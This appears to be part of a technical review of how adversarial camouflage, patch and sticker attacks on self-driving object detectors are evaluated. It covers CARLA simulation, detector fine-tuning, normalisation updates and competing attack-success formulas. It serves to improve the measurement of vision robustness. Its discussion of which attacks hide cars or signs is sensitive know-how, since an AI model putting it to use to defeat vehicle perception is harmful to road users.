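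A lower clean baseline doesn't always come with a higher attack success rate. In a small comparison by Lian and colleagues, CornerNet detected 87% of clean pedestrians and VarifocalNet detected 80%, both lower than their recall on cars. AdvTexture, a pattern covering the person's whole surface, reduced these figures to 74% and 73%, for success rates of 15% and 9%. On cars, ACTIVE reached 27% and 50% against the same detectors. The attacks differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, but it does rule out a simple rule for converting clean recall into vulnerability.

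### Why the attacks did worse than in their original papers

For example, FCA lowered YOLOv5's score from 92.1% to 32.1% in the original paper. In PADetBench, FCA lowers YOLOv5's AP50 only from 88.6% to 80.7% and doesn't lower its recall. The measures and the versions of YOLOv5 may not match, but that can hardly account for a difference this large.

Lian and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise because their detectors are newer and more robust than those the attacks originally targeted, and because their frames cover a wider and harder range of conditions.

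The first explanation is plausible for the benchmark as a whole, because recent detectors such as RTMDet and the YOLO series lose little recall under any of the vehicle attacks. It doesn't explain the FCA result very well, because YOLOv5 was already one of the original victim models.

They tested the second explanation directly. They removed rain, snow, fog, night and distant views, then ran several camouflages again and compared the results with the scores published in the ACTIVE paper:

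| Detector | Source | Clean | DTA camouflage | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Published | 86 | 32 | 23 |
| YOLOv3 | Easier frames | 86 | 33 | 23 |
| YOLOv7 | Published | 93 | 59 | 42 |
| YOLOv7 | Easier frames | 93 | 60 | 41 |
| PVT | Published | 89 | 56 | 52 |
| PVT | Easier frames | 89 | 56 | 51 |

On the easier frames, the scores almost exactly matched the published ones. On the full set, YOLOv7 under ACTIVE has a recall of 93% and an AP50 of 76%, both far above 41. The detector has the same name in both tests, so the conditions are the more likely cause of the difference. Rain, darkness and distance may hide the details of the pattern and make the car look more like an ordinary dirty one.

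The evidence from PVT is less clear because the comparison doesn't specify its measure. PVT scores 51 under ACTIVE on the easier frames. On the full set, its recall is 83%, which would suggest that hard conditions weaken the attack, but its AP50 is 36%, which would suggest that they strengthen it.

Two other causes probably contribute. Wang, Jiang and colleagues optimised FCA for one specific car, and a texture fitted to one body may work less well on another. Three of the eight vehicle patterns in PADetBench were made for other purposes, one to fool detectors in aerial images and two to fool networks that estimate depth. Lian and colleagues included them to see whether they would also work on object detectors. Weak results for those three don't contradict their original papers.

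The three traffic sign attacks had little effect on any detector. RP2, usually the most damaging, lowered YOLOv5's recall on signs from 94% to 88%. Under AdvCam, some detectors found the attacked signs slightly more often than the clean ones.

### What easy scenes do to the result

If a detector misses many clean cars, the experimenter can usually fix the problem by choosing easier scenes. Clear weather, short distances and a car model that the detector recognises well all raise its detection rate on clean cars. This is reasonable, since a test measures little on frames where the detector can't find the clean car. But the result then applies only to those scenes.

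Lian and colleagues also made several smaller sets of 100 frames each to study one factor at a time, such as weather, distance or camera angle. In one of these sets, which had easy scenes, 41 of the 48 detectors found the clean car in every frame. Faster R-CNN's clean recall rose from 85% on the full set to 100%, and its recall under ACTIVE rose from 27% to 77%, so ACTIVE's success rate against it fell from 68% to 23%.

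ACTIVE looked stronger than usual against some detectors in the set that varied the camera's vertical angle. YOLOv5 found every clean car in both this set and the full set, but ACTIVE cut its recall to 74% in this set and by less than one point in the full set. So an attack's measured effect can differ greatly between two sets of scenes even when the clean baseline is perfect in both.

A high clean score can't show whether a choice of scenes was fair, because the choice can barely change the clean score while greatly changing the score under attack. Selecting clear weather and close views raised YOLOv7's clean score only from an AP50 of 91% to 93, but lowered its score under ACTIVE from 76% to 41, assuming the smaller test also used AP50.

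In a grid like PADetBench's, an experimenter who kept three of the ten weather conditions and the three nearest of the five distances would have 1,296 of the 7,200 frames left, or 18%. A success rate from those frames applies only to nearby cars in good weather. The attack might do better or worse in the other 82%.

Testing only at short distances limits what we can conclude about driving. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in under a second and a half. A camouflage that works only within 20 metres may act too late to matter, because the detector has already had many chances to find the car from farther away. One that works at 60 metres could be more dangerous, but a detector trained on real images is also more likely to miss the car at that distance even without camouflage. Attacks are therefore often hardest to test at the distances that matter most for safety.

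Using a single car model causes a similar problem. Wu and colleagues tested only one, and a different colour or body shape could have changed both the clean score and the drop under attack. CARLA offers more than 40 vehicles, so the experimenter can run the victim detector on all of them in ordinary paint before choosing. If the detector finds nearly every saloon but misses half the vans, a van would be a poor baseline, and results from one saloon would support a claim about that saloon only.

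The experimenter should choose the scenes using only the detector's results on clean frames, and fix the choice before running the attack. Someone who has already seen the attack results can drop foggy frames because the camouflage failed in them, then cite the detector's poor clean score as the reason. Readers can check whether the selection changed the result if the experimenter also reports clean and attacked scores for the dropped scenes, broken down by weather and distance.

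## Adapting the detector to the simulator

Instead of choosing easier scenes, the experimenter can adapt the detector to the simulator using rendered frames before the attack starts. This simulator-adapted victim usually misses fewer cars when there is no attack, so such misses make up a smaller share of the failures counted under attack. But it is no longer the detector that other people download, and the adaptation may have made it easier or harder to fool.

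The mildest adaptation adjusts some stored averages and leaves the learned weights unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training on simulator images and can change every weight. The most drastic option is to train a detector from scratch on simulator images alone.

### Updating the normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a standard range. A network turns an image into many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern, such as a vertical edge. For each value x in a channel, the layer computes

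y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch of images and also keeps a running average of both. During testing, it uses the running averages, which reflect the statistics of photographs if the network was trained on them.

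Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in photographs, but 1.4 and 0.5 in rendered frames. A value of 1.9 is high for a rendered frame, and leaving out γ and β, normalizing it with the rendered-frame statistics gives 1.0. Normalizing it with the photograph statistics gives −0.1, slightly below average, so the later layers get the wrong signal.

Updating the statistics takes three steps:

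1. **Collect clean frames.** The experimenter renders ordinary scenes with no patch or camouflage. They need no labels.
2. **Run them through the network.** The normalisation layers are in training mode and all the weights are frozen, so only the running averages change.
3. **Switch back to testing mode.** If the experimenter forgets this, the layers will compute fresh statistics from the test frames, including the attacked ones.

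The update can easily be incomplete. By default, the software library PyTorch gives each new batch a weight of 10% in the running average. After 100 frames, 35% of the old average remains if the frames were processed in batches of ten, and 7% if they were processed in batches of four. A paper should therefore report the batch size and the number of passes as well as the number of frames.

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *CARLA-GEAR*, used this kind of adaptation. Their tool, CARLA-GeAR, generates test sets with patches on roadside billboards or the back of a truck. They moved a virtual camera to random places in a CARLA city, with no billboards present, and saved 100 frames. With these they updated the "batch normalization parameters" of three networks. DDRNet and BiSeNet do semantic segmentation, which means they assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, and AdaBins estimates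 depth from a single image. (If "parameters" includes γ and β, the update went a little further than the three steps above and needed labels.)

Leaving out the billboards was sensible because the frames then contained neither the patch nor the surface it would appear on. However, the frames apparently came from the same city as the tests, so the new statistics reflect that city's mix of road, buildings and sky as well as CARLA's rendering.

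Nesti and colleagues mention updating only these three of their seven networks. Of the two that estimate depth from single images, they updated AdaBins but apparently not GLPDepth, so comparing the two would mean comparing an adapted victim with an unadapted one.

Even this mild change can alter how the network responds to an attack. Suppose an adversarial patch pushes the channel in the example above to 4.0. The old statistics normalize that to 2.0 and the new ones to 5.2, because dividing by a smaller standard deviation magnifies unusual values. In a channel that varies more in rendered frames than in photographs, the update would shrink the patch's signal instead. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger across thousands of channels.

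CARLA-GeAR makes this easy to check. For each of ten attack situations, it has 50 frames with a patch made for the network, 50 with a random patch and 50 with no patch. All three sets use the same random seed, so only the patch differs. An experimenter could run the network on them with the old statistics and again with the new ones, without rendering more frames.

Nesti and colleagues also made the simulator more like the training photographs. They excluded heavy rain, puddles, night and fog because the networks' training datasets didn't cover them. They tried five milder weather settings and found that the attack's strength barely depended on them, then chose clear noon because the networks did slightly better in it. These choices avoid blaming the simulator for misses that would also happen in real fog, but they limit the results to good weather. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a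 clear domain shift remains and raises doubts about applying the results to real roads.

Many transformers can't be updated this way because they use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input and has no stored averages to replace.

### Fine-tuning on rendered frames

Fine-tuning continues the detector's training from its published weights, using labelled rendered frames. In each step, the network makes predictions for a few frames, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the simulator's labels, and an optimiser moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The experimenter stops when the detector's score on rendered frames not used for training no longer improves, and freezes the weights before testing the attack.

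The simulator provides the labels with almost no effort, but the network may learn shortcuts. If the tuning frames show only a few car models on a few streets, it can reduce its loss by memorising those cars and streets, and the loss does not penalise it for becoming worse at recognising cars in photographs.

Before CARLA-GeAR, the same group had fine-tuned its networks. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tuned three segmentation networks on 600 frames from CARLA's Town01 map and then attacked them with billboards in the same town. They scored the networks by mean IoU, which measures how well the predicted and true pixels of each class overlap and averages this over the classes. Cityscapes is a dataset of street photographs:

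| Network | Original weights, Cityscapes | Tuned weights, Town01 validation frames | Tuned weights, three billboard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.61 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.64 |

The tuned networks still did worse in CARLA than the original networks did on photographs, even though the tuning frames and test scenes came from the same town. Some of this gap is due to the measure, which gives a rare class as much weight as the road, even when that class has only a few pixels in the CARLA frames and can score zero.

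The follow-up paper *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) reports that the networks needed fine-tuning to reach acceptable performance in CARLA. A weak clean score after tuning therefore doesn't always mean the work was careless.

Random patches on the billboards had little effect on these networks. In one scene, DDRNet scored 0.62 with no patch, 0.62 with a random patch and 0.49 with an optimised one. In another, BiSeNet scored 0.47, 0.44 and 0.31 under the same three conditions. Optimisation accounted for all of DDRNet's drop and most of BiSeNet's, so fine-tuning need not make a network fragile to every unfamiliar poster.

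### Two YOLO detectors and a random patch

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with fine-tuned car detectors in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*. They found that the public versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 did poorly on CARLA frames. Before creating any attack, they fine-tuned both detectors on CARLA data, starting from the COCO weights.

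The need for this depends on the scenes, since an unadapted YOLOv5 found nearly all the clean cars in PADetBench.

Li and colleagues optimised a patch and two camouflages, DAS and TPA, on frames from CARLA's Town06. They tested them in Town04, on 400 frames captured while the target car was driving. Their attack success rate is (n₀ − n₁) / n₀, where n₀ is the number of cars detected without the attack and n₁ the number detected with it. They also tested a random patch and a camouflage of random noise:

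| Target car in Town04 | YOLOv5 AP50 | YOLOv5 ASR | YOLOv3 AP50 | YOLOv3 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 99.8% | – | 99.5% | – |
| Random patch | 24.3% | 75.4% | 45.4% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial patch | 16.5% | 86.5% | 36.0% | 83.3% |
| Random camouflage | 98.2% | – | 99.3% | – |
| DAS camouflage | 56.2% | 80.3% | 65.8% | 74.2% |
| TPA camouflage | 62.5% | 75.1% | 63.9% | 76.3% |

Fine-tuning made the detector's clean scores almost perfect, so misses on clean images can hardly explain the success rates. A reader who saw only the clean score and the 86.5% figure would conclude that the adversarial patch was very effective.

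But a random patch already had a success rate of 75.4% against YOLOv5. If YOLOv5 found the car in all 400 clean frames, the random patch hid it in about 302 of them and the adversarial patch in 346, so the optimisation accounts for about 44 frames. Against YOLOv3, the random patch achieved 66.8%, and the optimisation added 16.5 percentage points.

The camouflages have a larger effect than the patch when each is compared with a random pattern of the same kind. On YOLOv5, the optimised patch lowered AP50 to 16.5%, about 8 points below the random patch's 24.3%, while the DAS camouflage scored 42 points below random camouflage. The camouflage results are therefore much better evidence of an adversarial effect, although Li and colleagues conclude that camouflage is less effective and the patch does hide the car more often in most of the table.

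The success rates for camouflage also depend on a confidence threshold. An AP50 of 56.2% requires the detector to find at least 56.2% of the cars at some threshold, yet a success rate of 80.3% means it missed about four-fifths of them. Presumably YOLOv5 still put boxes on many camouflaged cars, but with confidence scores too low to count as detections.

Occlusion is an obvious explanation for why a random patch hides a car from a detector that finds nearly every clean one. The patch covers parts of the car such as the rear window or the number plate. Li and colleagues placed the camera 20 metres behind the car when they collected frames for optimising the attacks. If the test used the same view, every image showed only the rear, and a large patch there could hide most of what makes it look like a car. Random camouflage changes the colours but leaves the car's shape visible, which fits its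 tiny effect.

Occlusion is probably not the only cause, since YOLOv5 had a much higher AP50 in Town03 with a random patch. Covering the same amount of bodywork should reduce AP50 by a similar amount in both towns, unless the patches or views differed.

Narrow tuning data could have made the occlusion problem worse. A detector tuned on thousands of intact CARLA cars may depend on a few details always visible in them, such as the tail lights. Li and colleagues also used a momentum of 0.99 in their optimiser, where 0.9 is common. Momentum carries earlier steps forward, and when successive steps point the same way, 0.99 makes them up to ten times as long as 0.9 does at the same learning rate. The tuned weights could therefore have moved far from the originals, but the score for ordinary paint isn't enough to tell whether they did.

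The tuning frames may also have come from the test towns. Li and colleagues list the towns they used to optimise and test the attacks, but not those they used to tune the detectors. Qiao and colleagues found that detectors can perform much worse on CARLA maps they weren't trained on, so any overlap could inflate the clean score. But overlap alone wouldn't explain why a random patch hides the car.

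In the published results, both tuned detectors found the car in random camouflage almost as well as in ordinary paint, so they don't fail whenever a car has unfamiliar paint. The results don't show whether occlusion or narrow tuning caused the misses, because every patch covered part of the car and every detector had the same kind of tuning. Running the original COCO weights on the same frames would help. If the original YOLOv5 found most of the cars with random patches, the tuning would be the likely cause. If it missed them too but still found most of the clean cars, occlusion would be more likely.

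### A tuned detector that still missed 300 objects

GARD, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, evaluated defences against adversarial attacks, partly in CARLA. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a CARLA tool for collecting test images for such research, with the adversarial pattern rendered as part of the scene.

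One GARD test used 20 overhead images of streets, each with a green rectangular screen that the attacker could cover with a pattern. The test pasted the pattern onto finished images, so *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the scenes to render the pattern in CARLA. The target detector was a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO and then fine-tuned on CARLA frames to find vehicles and pedestrians.

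Some of their attacks could change each colour value by only a few steps on the 0–255 scale, so that the altered picture looked almost the same as the original. The starting picture was an ordinary piece of city art. This table gives the AP50, the number of missed objects and the number of boxes on empty background, over all 20 images:

| Pattern on the screen | AP50 | Missed objects | Background boxes |
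|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 44.8% | 303 | 10 |
| Plain green | 44.7% | 302 | 10 |
| City art | 43.3% | 306 | 15 |
| City art, changed by up to 2 steps | 33.2% | 342 | 44 |
| City art, changed by up to 8 steps | 4.2% | 436 | 110 |
| Unlimited changes | 0.0% | 476 | 157 |

The detector missed about 15 objects per image without an attack. Even under the strongest attack, nearly two-thirds of the 476 misses could be objects that it also missed without a patch. The remaining misses still show a large effect, but a raw count of misses would greatly exaggerate it.

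AP50 exaggerates the misses for a different reason, which is that false boxes also lower it. The 8-step attack cut AP50 by 90%, but missed objects rose by only 42%, from 306 to 436. Much of the fall in AP50 came from false boxes. Xu and colleagues say that in the strongest attack, very confident false boxes outranked the correct ones.

Ordinary pictures on the screen had little effect on detection, as with the billboards in Town01. In both tests the pattern was beside the objects to be detected and hid few of them, whereas Li and colleagues put their patch on the car. This difference supports the idea that occlusion explains part of their random patch's effect, though the networks and scenes also differ.

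Armory, the software platform that supplied the Faster R-CNN, has published scores for several CARLA test sets. The detectors in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* were probably also tuned on CARLA. These are the results for undefended detectors that use colour images only, with an attack called Adversarial Patch:

| Test set | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Clean miss rate | Attacked miss rate |
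|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, development (31 images) | 0.76 | 0.54 | 19% | 32% |
| Street, test (20 images) | 0.79 | 0.38 | 16% | 40% |
| Overhead, development (20 images) | 0.65 | 0.05 | 29% | 80% |
| Overhead, test (15 images) | 0.60 | 0.04 | 42% | 81% |

In the overhead test set, more than half of the misses under attack could have happened without it. The effect of a weaker attack, Robust DPatch, is even harder to see. It raised the miss rate in the overhead development set from 29% to 40%, so up to 73% of the misses under attack may have happened anyway.

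The overhead scenes had more clean misses than the street scenes, although CARLA rendered both. Small or partly hidden objects are a likely reason, and more tuning may not help the detector find them. When Armory added depth images to the colour images, the clean miss rate fell from 16% to 3% in the street test set but stayed at 29% in the overhead development set. Depth shows an object's shape whatever its colour, so colour and texture may have caused many of the street misses but few of the overhead ones.

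The attack lowered mAP by 0.22 in the street development set and by 0.41 in the street test set, although the clean scores were similar and the attack settings were the same. In sets of only 20 or 31 images, the choice of scenes can make an attack look nearly twice as strong.

### Training only on rendered frames

Some victim models have no earlier version to adapt. Qiao and colleagues trained four detectors from scratch on CARLA frames. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for software that drives in the simulator, without changing the competitors' weights, code or settings.

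The main advantage is that the experimenter doesn't have to choose any tuning frames or learning rates, and so can't accidentally create the weakness that the attack exploits. Other researchers can download the same programs, and the victim works in the environment its developers intended.

Of the detectors that researchers attack, those trained on simulator images are the least like the ones in real cars. Wong and colleagues know of no deployed system that uses the programs they attacked. A detector trained on a simulator may barely work outside it, as Lim and colleagues found with FCOS3D. A 90% success rate against such a detector can reveal a weakness in its design or help compare two attacks on it, but it is weak evidence of how an attack would perform against a detector trained on real road data.

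### Does an adapted detector represent a deployed one?

The best argument for adaptation is that deployed detectors are also adapted to their surroundings. A carmaker trains its detector on images from the cameras it will use, and wouldn't ship one that missed 40% of parked cars in daylight. A detector run in CARLA with unchanged public weights was never trained on the simulator's images. An adapted detector at least detects objects well there, so it represents a working product better than the original weights do.

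This argument is persuasive when the original detector performs badly. Extra training doubled the clean score of the BEVFormer-base network that Lyu and colleagues tested, so the attack had more correct detections to destroy.

But an adapted detector should resemble a deployed one in more than its high clean score. A deployed detector has probably seen dirty cars, cars with advertising on the doors and cars half hidden behind vans. Fine-tuning on a few hundred or thousand frames of clean CARLA cars teaches a detector none of this, and may weaken what it had already learned about such cars. Li and colleagues' YOLO detectors found almost every clean car but missed most of those with a random patch. A carmaker would presumably notice if its detector missed most cars with large stickers.

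An attack that succeeds against a detector adapted to the simulator shows that the pattern can fool that detector design, with that tuning, in the scenes tested. If matched random patterns reduce detection much less, the result also shows that the optimisation matters. The original weights could be more vulnerable, because they detect rendered cars with less confidence, or less vulnerable, because they were trained on broader data. The attacker has usually optimised the pattern against the adapted weights, so the pattern may exploit details that only those weights contain.

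The billboard experiments show how easily the original and fine-tuned versions of a network get mixed up. In CARLA, Nesti and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned ICNet. For their outdoor test, they printed a poster optimised against the original ICNet. The poster disturbed a sizeable area around the billboard but not distant parts of the image. Both experiments are reasonable, but the outdoor one can't confirm the simulator result because it used a different network and a different pattern.

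Running the original weights on the frames already rendered for the adapted victim takes little compute and can show whether the weakness existed without the adaptation. It did if the pattern hides cars that the original weights detect in the matching clean frames. If the pattern doesn't hide them, the attack may still be able to fool the original detector, but the experimenter would have to optimise a new pattern against that detector to find out.

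### Scoring the adapted detector on photographs

An experimenter should also run the adapted victim on real images, which few papers do. Together with the original weights, this gives four clean scores. In this invented example, two teams have fine-tuned the same detector:

| Weights | Detection rate in photographs | Detection rate in rendered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% |
| Tuned by team A | 87% | 93% |
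| Tuned by team B | 45% | 96% |

Team B's detector has the best score in the simulator, but it has lost half of its ability to find real cars. A paper that reported only the last column would hide that loss and make Team B's detector look like the better one to test attacks on. Team A's detector now works on CARLA images and still works on photographs, so attack results against it are more relevant to real driving.

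The segmentation results from Town01 cover only two of the four combinations of weights and test images: the original weights on photographs and the tuned weights in CARLA. Lyu and colleagues reported scores for both the original and the tuned weights in CARLA. Neither pair of scores shows how well the tuned network still performs on photographs of real streets.

Both versions should be tested on photographs that neither has trained on, with the same classes and scoring rules. Otherwise, a detector tuned to find only vehicles and pedestrians, like the one in the GARD test, would lose points for ignoring bicycles. Including photographs of partly hidden cars and cars with stickers or unusual paint also helps, because the average over ordinary cars may not reveal worse performance on them.

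If the score on photographs falls sharply, the experimenter can lower the learning rate, stop earlier or mix real images into the fine-tuning. The last is the most direct fix, since the loss then penalises errors on real images. The tuning frames should come from different towns than the test frames and contain none of the test patterns, because training on those patterns would turn the adaptation into a defence against them.

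After a normalisation update, the adapted network may do badly on photographs simply because its statistics now describe rendered frames. If only the statistics changed, no learned weights have been lost, and restoring the old statistics brings back the original detector exactly. Comparing the detector's results on the same attacked frames under the old and new statistics is more useful than testing it on photographs.

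A good score on photographs doesn't prove that the adapted detector is as hard to fool as the original. VarifocalNet and DDQ, for example, had similar clean recall in PADetBench but very different resistance to camouflage. To test this, the experimenter can paste the adversarial patch and a random one onto cars in the photographs and run both versions of the detector on the edited images. Pasted patches lack realistic lighting, but both versions get the same images. If the random patch hides far more cars from the adapted version than from the original, the adaptation has made the detector more fragile.

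## Computing attack success when the clean baseline is weak

Whether the experimenter keeps the original detector or adapts it, the detector will miss some objects that carry no attack. How those misses count depends on the formula for the attack success rate, and papers use several formulas under that name.

Let c be the share of clean frames in which the victim detects the target, and a the share of attacked frames in which it does. In the earlier camouflage example, c was 60% and a was 45%. The four common measures then give these results:

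| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw miss rate | 1 − a | 55% |
| Relative drop | 1 − a/c | 25% |
| Absolute drop | c − a | 15 points |
| Hidden share | share of the cleanly detected targets that the victim misses under attack | 25% to 92% |

The hidden share comes out as a range because c and a alone don't determine it.

### Which papers use which formula

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used the raw miss rate. They stuck two adversarial stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from 30 feet away until it left the picture. Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 146 of 230 frames, which they reported as a 63.5% success rate. Their results don't include a miss rate for an ordinary sign filmed the same way. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) applies the same formula to a parked car with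 screens attached to its sides and back.

Eykholt's group had used a stricter rule a year earlier. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), which attacks road sign classifiers, counts a picture as a success only if the classifier was right about the clean sign from the same distance and angle. It then divides by the number of clean pictures the classifier got right, so the result is a hidden share. The paper excludes the remaining pictures because something other than the pattern could have caused the error. The main classifier recognised every clean sign in these tests, so the raw miss rate would have worked just as well there.

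In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) follow the stricter rule. Their digital attack erases objects from roadside camera video. They exclude frames in which the detector found nothing before the attack, since there is nothing to erase, and report success in 94.48% of the rest.

Lian and colleagues use the relative drop in recall or AP, and Li and colleagues use the relative drop in the number of detected cars. A 25% relative drop in recall or the count means that the victim detector finds a quarter fewer cars. The same drop in AP50 doesn't necessarily mean this, because false boxes also lower AP50.

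*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses two different rules to compute attack success. For attacks that hide a traffic sign, it counts the frames in which the detector found the clean sign but missed the attacked one, then divides by all frames. A perfect attack on a detector with c = 60% would therefore score only 60%. For attacks that change the sign's class, the paper divides only by the frames in which the detector recognised the object. Its success rates for hiding and misclassification have different maximum values, so they are not directly comparable.

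A raw miss rate measured in a simulator doesn't show how often the victim detector would miss an attacked car on a road, because some of the misses come from the rendering and wouldn't happen there. Measured on a road, the raw miss rate would be useful, because people near a self-driving car are at risk whether camouflage or fog caused the miss.

### What a falling clean rate does to each measure

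Take an attack that always hides half of the cars that the victim would otherwise find, and never makes it find a car it would otherwise miss. Only the clean detection rate changes in this invented example:

| Clean detections in 100 frames | Attacked detections | Raw miss rate | Relative drop | Absolute drop | Change in relative drop from one more attacked detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 48 | 52% | 50% | 48 points | 1 point |
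| 60 | 30 | 70% | 50% | 30 points | 2 points |
| 20 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 50% | 2 points | 25 points |

The raw miss rate climbs towards 100% even though the attack is equally strong in every row. A camouflage with no effect would still give raw miss rates of 4%, 40%, 80% and 96%.

The absolute drop shrinks when the clean baseline is weak, because a detector can't lose more detections than it had. It is therefore a poor way to compare victims with different clean baselines, such as BEVFormer-base before and after its extra training.

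The relative drop stays at 50% but becomes very sensitive to chance. With four clean detections, a single frame moves it by 25 points. If the victim detects the clean car in 10% of scenes on average, there is a 12% chance that it detects none in a test of 20 independent scenes, and then the formula divides by zero.

The relative drop can also be negative, as Lian and colleagues report for many attacks on pedestrian detection. YOLOX has an AP50 of 44.8% on their clean pedestrians, and four of the twelve attack patterns raise it to between 45.7% and 46.0%. A negative value means only that the detector scored higher with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues describe such attacks as less effective than random guessing, but the formula doesn't compare the detector with guessing. They also suggest that a garish pattern may draw attention to the person, which is plausible, though a difference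 of one point could easily be noise.

The hidden share has the same small denominator as the relative drop, and it also excludes frames in which the victim missed the clean car. At a clean rate of 20%, that leaves 20 of every 100 frames, and these probably show large, nearby cars in good light. The attack could be stronger or weaker on these frames than on the rest. In Lian and colleagues' easier scenes, ACTIVE did better than on the full set against YOLOv7 but worse against Faster R-CNN.

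Two victim detectors with different clean detections also have their hidden shares computed over different frames. If one finds the clean car in 90 frames and the other in 30, the second is tested on frames where the car is much easier to detect. It is fairer to compare them only on the frames where both found the clean car, and to report how many there are.

### How far c and a determine the hidden share

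Each pair of frames falls into one of four groups:

| | Found under attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the clean frame** | unaffected | hidden |
| **Missed in the clean frame** | revealed | missed both times |

Write y for the hidden pairs and z for the revealed pairs, both as shares of all pairs. The clean detections are the unaffected and the hidden pairs, and the attacked detections are the unaffected and the revealed pairs. Subtracting one from the other gives

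c − a = y − z

and so y = c − a + z. Since z can't be negative, y is at least c − a. Dividing by c gives the lower bound on the hidden share, 1 − a/c, which is the relative drop. The two are equal if the attack reveals nothing.

For the upper bound, every hidden pair is a clean detection, so y can't exceed c. Every hidden pair is also a miss under attack, so y can't exceed 1 − a. Dividing both limits by c and taking the smaller one gives, for any a no greater than c,

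1 − a/c ≤ hidden share ≤ min(1, (1 − a)/c)

If a is greater than c, the lower bound is zero.

With c = 60% and a = 45%, the hidden share is between 25% and 92%. It is 25% if the camouflage hides 15 of 100 cars and reveals none, and 92% if it hides 55 and reveals all 40 that the victim had missed. The upper extreme is very unlikely, but a few revealed cars are normal, since a bright pattern can make a dark car stand out from a dark street.

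As long as 1 − a is no greater than c, the gap between the two bounds is (1 − c)/c. At a clean rate of 95%, the gap is 5 percentage points, so a reader can estimate the hidden share fairly well from two published averages. At 60%, the gap is 67 points. A weak baseline therefore makes the frame-by-frame results much more important, but papers usually leave them out.

An experimenter outdoors often can't record matching frames with and without the patch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) uses videos of cars with a patch and videos of the same cars without it, and the two sets have different numbers of frames. The paper divides the detector's average score for a car with the patch by its average score for the car without it. Because the frames aren't paired, the share of detected cars that the patch hides isn't defined.

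Digital attacks don't have this problem, because the clean image is always available. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), which covers aerial and satellite images, scores digital attacks using the detector's own results on the clean images as ground truth. The clean AP is then 100% by definition, and objects the detector had already missed can't count as successes. For its physical attacks on 1:400 scale model aircraft, the study records the average confidence for 18 aircraft and treats those below 0.2 as unrecognised.

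With a simulator's paired frames, the four groups cost nothing beyond saving the detector's output for every frame.

A report of the hidden share also needs the number of revealed pairs. Suppose a victim is so unsure about a car that any change of paint can randomly change whether it finds the car. It might find the car in half of the clean frames and, independently, in half of the repainted ones. The hidden share would then be 50%, although the victim finds the car as often as before. There would be as many revealed pairs as hidden ones, so a reader who saw both numbers would notice that the repainting had not reduced detection overall.

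### A stop sign at nine distances

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) published enough detail in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* to show how much the choice of formula matters. They printed full-size stop signs with adversarial patterns, put them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured the detection rate in each from at least 400 video frames. The rates were meant as input for a driving simulation, but they come from real footage, so what follows is not specific to rendered images.

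These are the rates for YOLOv2 with an ordinary sign and with RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The last column follows from the other two:

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Attacked sign | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | −6.9% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | −10.5% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | undefined |
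| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% | undefined |

Wang, Luo and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 71.2%, which is the average raw miss rate over the nine ranges. The detection rates for the attacked sign add up to 259.1, an average of 28.8% per range, which leaves an average miss rate of 71.2%.

The detection rates for the ordinary sign add up to 302.6, an average of 33.6% per range. The same formula therefore gives a success rate of 66.4% for an attack that does nothing. RP2 raised this by 4.8 points, a relative drop in detection of 14.4%. Wang, Luo and colleagues' paper doesn't print an average for the ordinary sign, so the 66.4% and the figures derived from it are this report's calculations from the paper's table.

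Nearly all of the net effect comes from the last metre, between 4 and 5 metres, where the attack lowers the detector's score by 41.8 points. The other eight ranges together add a net 1.7 points.

The paper also reports a 33.1% success rate over the range that matters most for braking, which for this attack is 5 to 20 metres. YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 32.5% of the time over the same range, so the attack barely changed the average miss rate.

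The other victims show what happens with stronger baselines. FTE and SIB are two other published attacks on stop signs, and the redesigned RP2 is a version that Wang, Luo and colleagues optimised for the distances that matter for braking. Only the third column is in the paper as an overall figure:

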